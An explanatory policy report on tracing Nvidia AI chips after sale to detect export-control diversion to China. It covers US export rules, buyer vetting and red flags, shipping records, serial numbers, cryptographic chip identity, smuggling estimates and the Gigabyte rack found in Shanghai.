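# Tracing AI chips after sale: paper records and cryptographic chip identity

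## What does it take to trace an AI chip?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centers, such as the H100, H200, B200 and B300. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and it has tightened and loosened the rules several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these export controls. Restricted chips still reach China, often through companies in other Asian countries. This is a form of diversion, which means moving a controlled item to a user, use or place that its export authorisation does not cover.

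Catching diversion, or showing that it has not happened, requires following a particular chip after its maker sells it. Documentary tracing does this with papers, labels, serial numbers and people's statements. Chip identity instead gives each chip a unique secret key and a certificate from the maker, which the chip can use to prove which chip it is. Either method has to work on goods that change form several times before anyone switches them on and may change owners just as often.

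### From foundry to data center

Nvidia designs the B200 chip, and a foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), etches the design into silicon wafers, which are then cut into dies. The foundry's production records tie each die to a wafer and a manufacturing lot. The dies are packaged with memory, and the package is mounted on a circuit board to form a module. The module is the smallest unit a data center would handle and ordinarily the first with a serial number that a buyer can read.

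The module then goes into larger equipment. In the GB200 systems that Nvidia documents, one compute tray, a flat server that slides into a rack, holds four GPUs of the Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) and two general-purpose processors. *SuperServer srs-gb200-nvl72*, a specification sheet from the large American server maker Supermicro, lists 18 of these trays per rack, for a total of 72 GPUs. An invoice for "one rack" therefore covers 72 GPUs and may not identify any of them. Anyone who removes a tray from the rack, or a module from a tray, also separates it from the outer label. A record of a rack, tray or module helps trace the others only if someone recorded which contained which.

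A chip can also pass through several owners. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them. The direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators, cloud companies and AI developers. Nvidia has an invoice for each direct sale. The server maker knows which modules it put into each server and who bought the server. A distributor buys in bulk and sells to resellers, and each of them has purchase and sales records that cover one sale back and one sale forward.

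The freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for others, has a waybill listing a consignee, a weight and a description of the crates, and little reason to open them. Customs offices at both ends keep declarations. At the destination, the data center operator has an inventory of machines and rack positions, though if it only rents out floor space, the machines belong to a tenant. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worry about the freight stage. Their paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes preapproved logistics firms, as well as digital waybills to reduce forged paperwork.

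No party in this chain, including the chip's designer, has a complete record of it. Nvidia, for example, estimates that 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

US export law divides the journey differently. BIS (2016) defines an export of physical goods as an actual shipment out of the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) covers shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) covers a change of end use or end user within one foreign country, even if the machine doesn't move. So flying a server from California to Singapore is an export, trucking it on to Malaysia is a re-export, and selling it to another firm in Malaysia that will now run it is an in-country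 transfer.

According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), an item of US origin remains subject to US export regulations however many times it changes hands. Under separate rules described in the same guidance, foreign-made goods, such as a chip made in Taiwan, can also fall under US control if they contain enough controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology. Shipping a server from a Taiwanese factory to Kuala Lumpur can therefore count as a re-export under US law even if the server has never been in the United States.

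Each of these steps has its own destination, end user and end use, and each may need its own licence. A lawful first sale is therefore poor evidence that the third was lawful. Under the regulations, goods that merely pass through Malaysia on the way to China count as a shipment to China. But an investigator has to show where the goods were bound when they left, and the papers from the first sale will list Malaysia as the destination. Those papers can be entirely accurate even if the chips later reach China. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the GPUs into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

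### Which object, who holds it, and where is it?

Tracing an AI chip requires knowing which chip it is, who holds it, and where it is. People tend to treat these as one question because, for most goods in most warehouses, answering one also answers the others.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan sells server 4471, with eight B200s inside, to a cloud company in the Malaysian state of Johor. A year later, an engineer tests the eight modules and proves that they are the ones that left the factory in that server. But if she ran the test over a network, she still wouldn't know whether the server is in Johor or Shenzhen, or whether it belongs to the cloud company or to someone who bought it last week.

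Now suppose instead that she has reliable ownership records showing that the cloud company still owns server 4471. The company does still own it, but has moved it to a warehouse in Hong Kong. Or suppose she visits Johor and finds what appears to be server 4471, with the right label in the right rack. The label may be on an empty chassis or a different machine, or the cloud company may have sold the server to a Chinese buyer who left it there.

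Something close to the first case came up in November 2026. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia chips into servers, traced the serial numbers of machines reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The match identified the servers and their first buyer. Their location was known from other information, and a serial number match alone cannot show who held the servers in between.

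Even correct answers to all three questions don't show who is using the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* relays critics' point that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Much of the trade is rental. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) describes renting restricted chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies as generally legal, so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Tracing is relevant to that condition, which concerns ownership, but it does not reveal whose model is running.

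### Keys, signatures and certificates

Chip identity relies on public-key cryptography, which web browsers also use to check that they have reached a bank's real website. A device holds a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. In the elliptic-curve schemes common in modern hardware, the private key is a very large random number *d*. The public key is a point *Q* on an agreed curve, which the device computes by adding together *d* copies of a fixed starting point *G*, so that *Q = dG*. Computing *Q* from *d* is fast, and the scheme is safe as long as nobody can feasibly compute *d* from *Q*.

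The device can use its private key to make a digital signature. It performs a calculation on a message using *d* and sends out the result. The key never leaves the device. Anyone who has the message, the signature and *Q* can check the signature, and the check succeeds only if the signer had *d* and the message has not changed since it was signed. If the checker picks a fresh random number and has the device sign it, an impostor can't pass the check by reusing a signature copied from an earlier exchange.

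A valid signature shows only that some device holds the private key matching a given public key, though, and a forger can generate a key pair as easily as Nvidia can. To link a public key to a particular device, the chip's maker issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to that device and signs it with the maker's own private key. The checker, who already has the maker's public key from a trusted source, first verifies the certificate and then the chip's signature. This method assumes that the maker certified only keys inside genuine chips and that nobody has since extracted the chip's private key.

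According to Grunewald, in his interview with Transformer, modern GPUs can already identify themselves in this way. A successful check identifies a chip far better than a sticker does, because it tests the silicon and not the box around it. The signature doesn't show who owns the chip or where it is, although the time a signed reply takes to arrive can put an upper limit on how far away the chip is.

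### How many chips have gone to China?

Nobody has counted the diverted chips, so every total is a model estimate. Most later work starts from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. The model simulates two smuggling routes many times with varying inputs. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server makers or chip makers and sending on a portion. As a rough cross-check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, a figure CNAS's researchers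 thought unreliable.

Later estimates often use H100-equivalents, since a newer chip does the work of several older ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed of these estimates. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

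Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales within China. For the first, it added up the public allegations, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents, then reduced the total for claims that might be false or overstated and increased it for undetected cases. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024, a range from CNAS) by the volume each might handle, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. This gave 700,000. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones, all as Epoch AI compiled them.

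| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100-equivalents (median and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, which makes their closeness less reassuring. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model and several of the inputs from CNAS.

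The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of how many chips have been diverted. If investigators have found 100,000 diverted chips, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of 125,000, and a rate of 10 percent implies a million. Epoch AI settled on a median of about 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives 10 to 60. There is no direct evidence to choose between them, because undetected smuggling leaves no case file.

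Two cases also make up almost nine tenths of the list of allegations. One is a US indictment over $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, in which prosecutors specify only $510 million worth as having reached China. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI had already allowed in its model for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. Without them, the list would total about 171,000 H100-equivalents instead of 282,000.

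On the whole, evidence published since then suggests a higher figure. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments in trade records for 2023 to 2025, worth only about $13.4 million. But it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so its total is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the full amount. Customs statistics suggest a much larger total. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of treating goods in transit.

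Grunewald cites press reports that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. This is the largest single claim and among the hardest to check. The reports rely on two people who know the intermediary involved, and it is unclear how far these chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. If the figure is right, the network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

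## What must sellers check, and what do the records prove?

US export law does not require sellers to guarantee where their chips end up. Until November 2026, a company selling B200 servers to a Malaysian buyer usually needed no licence. Whether the sale was lawful depended largely on what the seller knew about the buyer, or had avoided finding out. Investigators can later follow the paperwork from such a sale, and the seller can use it as a defence.

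### The knowledge standard

Part 772 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, defines "knowledge" more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes awareness of a high probability that a fact is true or will become true, as well as certainty. BIS can infer that awareness from signs that someone consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. For example, a sales manager might get a customer's delivery instructions from an office in Shenzhen and ask colleagues to keep such emails out of the file. She may well have knowledge in this sense, even though nobody told her where the servers were going.

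Sellers may not deliberately avoid learning facts that would reveal a problem with a sale, which export lawyers call self-blinding. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the main official document on vetting buyers of AI chips, restates this ban. It also restates that a party may not go ahead with a transaction if it knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. This rule applies to a reseller in Penang as well as a server maker in California.

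BIS can also give companies knowledge by publishing what it believes. In another May 2025 document, it said that certain Chinese-designed chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend line, had probably been made in breach of US rules. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, this gave the whole industry the knowledge that BIS had. Another law firm's note, Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, treats the May 2025 documents as preparation for more cases based on the "high probability" part of the definition of knowledge.

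The regulations also contain older "Know Your Customer" guidance, which turns the standard into a procedure. The seller determines the product's control category and whether the destination needs a licence. It checks the parties' names against government lists, asks who will use the goods and for what, and looks for red flags, meaning signs of possible diversion. If it finds none, it may accept the customer's account and has no general duty to verify it. If it finds one, it must keep asking until it has a satisfactory explanation. If it can't get one, it must drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. The duty to investigate therefore depends on the information that reaches the seller, most of which comes from the buyer.

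### Lists, owners and signed statements

The US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List, which combines BIS's Entity List with lists from the Treasury and State Departments. Sellers can check a name against it in seconds. The check is good at stopping known offenders who use their own names, but it doesn't stop those who buy through a newly registered company, because that company isn't on the list yet.

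Ownership is harder to check and matters more. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, wherever the buyer is located. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Sales of these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore have needed a licence since November 2023.

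The rules are looser for companies that belong to a firm on the Entity List. BIS extended its restrictions to these affiliates in September 2025, then suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, a listed firm's unlisted subsidiary can pass a name check, and if the parent's headquarters are outside Group D:5 and Macau, the headquarters rule doesn't apply to it either. A seller who learns of the connection still has reason to ask questions.

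Sellers ask for an end-user statement to find out about owners and users. BIS suggests that it give the customer's line of business and role in the deal, the addresses for delivery and installation, and the headquarters of the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents. The customer states whether it will use the goods itself, hold them as stock, resell them to a named buyer or rent out computing power. It also promises to obey US export rules and to require its own customers to do the same. The person who signs gives their name, title and phone number. The seller then looks for mismatches, such as a phone number from a country where the customer supposedly has no office. Refusal to sign part of the statement may also be a red flag.

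These are recommendations, and BIS says they are not meant to replace the certificates that companies already use. A seller that ignored them would still have trouble arguing later that it had no way of knowing.

### Checks on the data center

The most useful advice in the 2025 BIS guidance is that sellers get a written attestation from the data center, rather than the buyer, that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the building can run the type of server in question. BIS calls site visits a best practice and accepts independent certified auditors as an alternative. Power and cooling are hard to fake, so a buyer who wants 500 AI chips delivered to an office suite will fail this test.

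BIS also recommends extra scrutiny for data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips, because they could supply enough computing power to train large AI models for Chinese customers. An eight-GPU B200 server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so ten megawatts would run roughly 700 servers, or 5,600 chips, before allowing for cooling. The threshold is better suited to detecting large-scale rental than smuggling, since smuggling can be profitable with far fewer chips.

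An attestation also has a more basic limit. It establishes that the servers could run in the building, but not that they will arrive or stay there.

### A new reseller and the eleven red flags

Suppose that in mid-2025 a server maker gets an order for 64 B200 servers (512 chips), costing tens of millions of dollars, from Rimba Compute, a fictional reseller in Kuala Lumpur. Rimba's founders registered it three months ago. It has a one-page website and a virtual office, and wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder's warehouse. It says it has customers lined up but won't name them.

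Now suppose that the same people spend a year preparing to buy for the same hidden client in China. They rent a proper office and hire two engineers, who put up a decent website. Rimba presents itself as a small cloud company, leases space in a real data center in Johor and gives that as the delivery address. Two Malaysian citizens hold the shares on paper. The table compares both versions against the red flags in BIS's guidance.

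| Red flag | Rimba after three months | Rimba after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 | Raised | Raised |
| Customer received some before then and far more since | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Residential address, no other place of use, and too many chips for personal use | Clear | Clear |
| Little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between language versions of the website | Raised | Clear |
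| Unknown installation address, or undisclosed headquarters or parent | Raised | Clear on paper |
| Consignee, such as a freight forwarder, whose business has no use for many AI chips | Raised | Clear |
| Address the same as, or similar to, a listed party's | Clear | Clear |
| End user has no premises of its own, only a virtual office or the like | Raised | Clear |
| Purchaser's address in a country that already needs a licence for these chips | Clear | Clear |
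| Data center cannot confirm enough power, cooling or space | Raised, as Rimba names none | Clear, and true |
| Cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters | Does not apply | Clear, by signed statement |

The hurried company raises six flags, and no honest seller would ship to it. The patient one raises only one, because it bought no such chips before October 2022. In 2025 that was true of most new AI cloud companies anywhere. Buying an older firm would not help much, because if that firm had bought advanced chips before the controls, its sudden growth would raise the next flag on the list. Almost every customer whose demand has grown since 2022, honest or not, raises one of these two flags. A seller has to resolve the flag with an explanation, and "we are entering the AI business" is plausible.

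The patient company gives only two false answers, about its parent and its users. The seller could test the answer about the parent by asking where a young company with hardly any revenue got the money. BIS's older, general list of red flags includes a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers would normally finance. Neither the eleven newer flags nor the suggested end-user statement covers the source of funds. A server maker that asked for bank records might well find a wire from Hong Kong, although a careful client would send the money through another company first.

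All eleven flags also concern circumstances before the sale. The servers can go to Johor as promised and run there for a month, so a visiting auditor would find them in their racks. Rimba can then cancel the lease and ship them north. Until it does, the data center's attestation, the delivery address and the shipping papers are all accurate. Rimba doesn't need the cruder method of dressing up a site for inspectors.

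### Who writes the papers, and who could contradict them?

A server shipment produces many paper records. How much each one proves depends on who wrote it and whether anyone with independent knowledge could contradict it.

| Paper | Who writes it | What it records | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Goods, quantity, price, delivery address | The named end user, if it ordered nothing |
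| Commercial invoice | Seller | Goods sold, price, buyer | The buyer's bank and accounts |
| Export filing | Exporter, or a forwarder acting for it | Value, classification, destination, final consignee | Customs in the importing country |
| Bill of lading, or air waybill | Carrier or forwarder, largely from the shipper's description | Packages, weight, route, consignee | The receiving warehouse, or anyone who opens a crate |
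| Customs code | Exporter and importer, each on its own declaration | Type of goods | An inspecting officer, or the other country's declaration |
| End-use certificate | Buyer or end user | Who will use the goods, where and for what | The data center's operator, or a visitor to the site |

Rimba writes "Johor" on its purchase order, the seller copies it onto the invoice, and the forwarder copies it from the invoice onto the export filing and the waybill. An auditor sees four documents that agree, but they all repeat one statement by Rimba. Independent evidence has to come from people who checked something themselves, such as the carrier, who weighs the crates. A load of 64 of these servers weighs about nine tonnes, so if a later waybill describes the same load as a few hundred kilograms of spare parts, someone has falsified a record.

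Most countries' customs codes share the same first six digits under an international system, so officials can compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. But the four-digit heading for computers, 8471, covers laptops and office servers as well as AI servers, and even the six-digit code doesn't identify the chips inside. US export law has its own classification numbers, which separate controlled servers from ordinary ones, and a US exporter puts that number on its filing. A company that later moves the machines from Malaysia to China fills in other countries' forms, which are organised around the customs code.

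Many shipments never produce a US export filing, because exporters file only for goods leaving the United States. A server that a Taiwanese factory sends straight to Kuala Lumpur appears only in Taiwanese and Malaysian customs records, so US investigators must ask another government or the companies involved for information.

The trade papers can prove that a seller invoiced certain goods on a certain day and that a carrier took charge of crates for a named consignee. The end-use certificate proves that a particular person made a promise, and it is also evidence against the signer if the promise was false when it was signed. An investigator can learn little from the certificate about the machines after delivery.

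### The licence rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring government approval for many sales that had depended on the seller's judgement alone. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unacceptable, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. BIS will review applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The BIS rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

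This licence requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the seller believed the buyer. Rimba's supplier would now have to apply before shipping. The officials reviewing the application would see much the same papers as the supplier did, most of them from Rimba. However, they could also compare applications from different sellers and notice patterns that no single seller could see. For example, BIS could notice if Rimba's directors were also behind three other new companies, each buying from a different server maker.

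The same requirement covers transfers "within" a country, so Rimba would need a further licence to sell lawfully acquired servers to another firm there.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the final consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data center in Johor without a licence. The exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exclusion gives smugglers a reason to set up fronts in the United States. BIS evidently had domestic fronts in mind already in 2025, since several of its red flags apply explicitly to "domestic or foreign" customers.

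The rule also deals with rental. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore generally rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia lawfully. A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Group D:5 or Macau. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt.

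BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, or about 333 of the faster B200s, which would fill 42 eight-GPU servers. Rimba's 512 chips would use less than a tenth of the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny in 2025, but renting all of them to a Chinese company would exceed the new threshold by about half. Operators cannot get under the threshold by splitting customers between buildings, because the rule adds together data centers that are networked to work as a unit.

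The control also applies after the first sale. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data center that served only local customers later starts renting above the threshold to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a licence, whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original purchase. The rule still covers chips that are built into a foreign-made server. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The firm calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of those earlier arrangements contestable.

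The law now covers later owners fairly completely. But BIS learns of a transfer when someone applies for a licence or files a report, or when an investigator finds out, and someone who means to break the rule will not apply or report. The rental control also still depends on "knowledge", so a data center's operator has to find out who is behind each large tenant. The server maker had the same problem with Rimba.

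### Liability and enforcement

Documentary checks have several advantages over any new technical scheme. They require some staff time and occasional travel, but no chip redesign. They also cover hardware sold years ago, since an H100 delivered in early 2023 left an invoice and a waybill. Most importantly, they create legal liability. If someone signs a statement that servers will be installed in Johor after promising them to a buyer in Shenzhen, the statement and proof of that promise give a prosecutor evidence of intent, which an ordinary invoice does not provide.

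Violations can bring civil or criminal penalties, according to *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, a client note from the law firm Reed Smith. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US national security interests, even if the company has broken no US export rule. For a cloud company that depends on American chips, this may be worse than a fine.

Liability works best against companies that expect to be in business in five years. A shell company can close, which leaves investigators with only the seller to pursue. The seller can defend itself with its records of the checks it made at the time. This defence is stronger when the shell's papers were convincing, so after a well-prepared diversion there may be nobody left to punish. Sellers have reason to collect documents, but less reason to look for facts that would make them lose the sale. The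 ban on self-blinding is meant to correct this, but enforcing it requires proof of what employees chose not to ask.

Nvidia has a different problem, since it may never deal with the company that ends up running its chips. It does sometimes look further down the chain, as it did when it audited Megaspeed. *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) says that in October 2026 US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling. Nvidia is well placed to notice when several server makers are supplying the same unfamiliar customer, provided they tell it who their customers are.

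BIS officers can also visit a buyer abroad before the agency grants a licence, or inspect the goods after delivery. Each visit requires staff and usually the host government's consent, so BIS can inspect only a fraction of what companies ship. The November rule adds licence applications from five countries to this workload, and BIS (2026) did not mention any new staff when it announced the rule. According to the same announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) that the rule followed press reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored chip smuggling.

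An article on a small news site, Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five. It also questions what extra licensing will achieve that better enforcement of the existing controls would not. This is a fair question. With a licence requirement, the government no longer has to prove what the seller knew about the buyer to show that a sale needed a licence. That makes an unlicensed sale easier to prosecute, but it does not help detect one. Companies may also get less help in complying. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for CSIS, describes a Commerce Department that is stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry.

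Other governments hold records that BIS lacks. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 the trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by Speedmatrix had later left Malaysia lawfully. The ministry can use import declarations to count the servers that arrived and permits to count those that left with permission. If the totals differ, it still has to find out which machines are missing.

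## How far can a serial number follow a server?

Investigators need serial numbers to find out which machines are missing, because each number refers to only one server. In late November and early December 2026, reporters used serial numbers to identify hundreds of servers with restricted chips in China. They worked from loan documents and the server makers' websites.

### Where the numbers are

Server 4471, the imaginary eight-GPU machine in Johor, has at least nine serial numbers, one for the server and one for each B200 module. The server's own number appears in several places, and anyone trying to disguise the machine has to change or remove it in each one.

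| Where the number is | Who assigns it | What it takes to read it | How someone could copy or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton or crate | Server maker, or a distributor that repacks | A bar code scanner, no power | Print a new label, or put other goods in the box |
| Label on the chassis, tray or rack | Server maker | Access to the machine, no power | Peel it off and swap it, or print a duplicate |
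| Server's management controller | Server maker | Mains power and a login | Overwrite it with service tools |
| Label on the GPU module | Nvidia | Usually an open server, no power | Print a duplicate |
| GPU's reply to software | Nvidia | A running server, usually with Nvidia's driver | Alter the software that displays the reply |

Labels are quick to read, but a carton's label only describes what someone packed. For GPUs that come as separate cards, NVIDIA (2023) directs owners to a sticker and bar code on the card's rear plate. A technician would ordinarily have to shut down and open the server to read the labels on B200 modules, and a data center operator with paying customers will not want to do that often.

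The management controller is a separate computer on the server's motherboard. Administrators use it to restart or diagnose the server remotely, and it runs whenever the server has mains power, even if the main processors are off. The same Nvidia guide lists the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo servers as places to look up a GPU's serial number. It also lists Redfish, a standard interface that lets one program query controllers from many makers. An auditor with the right logins could in principle collect the numbers for a whole data center without opening any machines. But the server's own serial number, as stored in the controller, can be changed. A replacement motherboard arrives without the old number, so server makers supply tools for entering it, and a smuggler could use the same tools to enter a different one.

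When the server is running, an administrator can also read a GPU's identifiers through Nvidia's driver. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, the driver's command-line tool, lists several, including the board's serial number, a long identifier called a UUID, and the PCI bus ID. The bus ID is no use for tracing because it identifies the slot and stays the same if the GPU is replaced. The UUID belongs to the GPU itself but doesn't match any printed label, so a shipping clerk can't record it from the outside.

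Some boards report no serial number. In *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one contributor checked output that others had posted and found that consumer GeForce cards, which many different companies make, always returned "N/A". The missing serial numbers matter because the fastest gaming cards are also under export control.

None of these replies comes with proof. The tool only prints text, and whoever controls the server can change it. A company that had secretly sold server 4471 could keep a copy of its last inventory and send it to the auditor every quarter. This would work because anyone who has seen a serial number can repeat it. Asking the chip to sign a fresh random number would expose the trick.

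### From a number to a buyer

A serial number is only useful with a database to look it up in. Workers at a server maker ordinarily scan the bar codes of the main parts during assembly, and the factory's system stores which modules went into which chassis. The sales system links the chassis number to an order and a customer. The warranty system holds the model and the date cover began, and makers often put a reduced version on their websites so owners can check their cover. Repair centers record each returned part and the serial number of any replacement module.

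Suppose an investigator gets hold of a loose B200 module in Shenzhen. Nvidia's sales records show which server maker bought it. The server maker's assembly records show that the module went into server 4471, and its sales records show that server 4471 went to the cloud company in Johor. If the server maker never recorded which modules it put in which server, the investigator can't trace the module past the server maker.

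Backward tracing starts from a server that someone has found and works back to its first buyer. It requires the server's serial number and the maker's records. It works equally well if the server has changed hands six times, because it skips the sales in between.

Forward tracing follows a server from its first sale through each resale to its present holder, so it requires a record from every seller. If sellers report 95 percent of resales, a server resold four times has a complete trail about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). This estimate is optimistic because it treats missing reports as accidents, while smugglers leave their sales out on purpose.

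Existing industry records are good enough for much backward tracing, but nobody has the records for forward tracing. Tracing backward requires someone to find the machine first. As TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) points out, serial numbers often help only after the fact.

### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, was in a Shanghai data center. The rack stands two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle.

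Bloomberg's evidence was a loan secured by the rack. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. Documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month gave the rack's serial number. The data center, known as the Yangtze River Delta Project, has ties to Megaspeed founder Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

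*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had built the rack. The database didn't list the buyer. Only Gigabyte could identify the buyer, and it declined, citing company policy.

By 30 November Gigabyte had searched its records and found the Malaysian shipment. The rack was a sample machine, and the company had obtained an export permit before sending it to the customer in late 2025, according to 黃 (2026), in *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清*. The permit covered a shipment to Malaysia, but it isn't clear which government issued it. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) calls it American. However, most sales to Malaysia needed no US licence in 2025, and Taiwan issues its own permits for strategic goods, so a Taiwanese permit would be less surprising.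 Gigabyte has not published the permit, as Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) notes.

Gigabyte's records of the rack stopped at that shipment. The company said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. It began comparing its internal data with customs documents and asked the customer for evidence of where the machine had gone.

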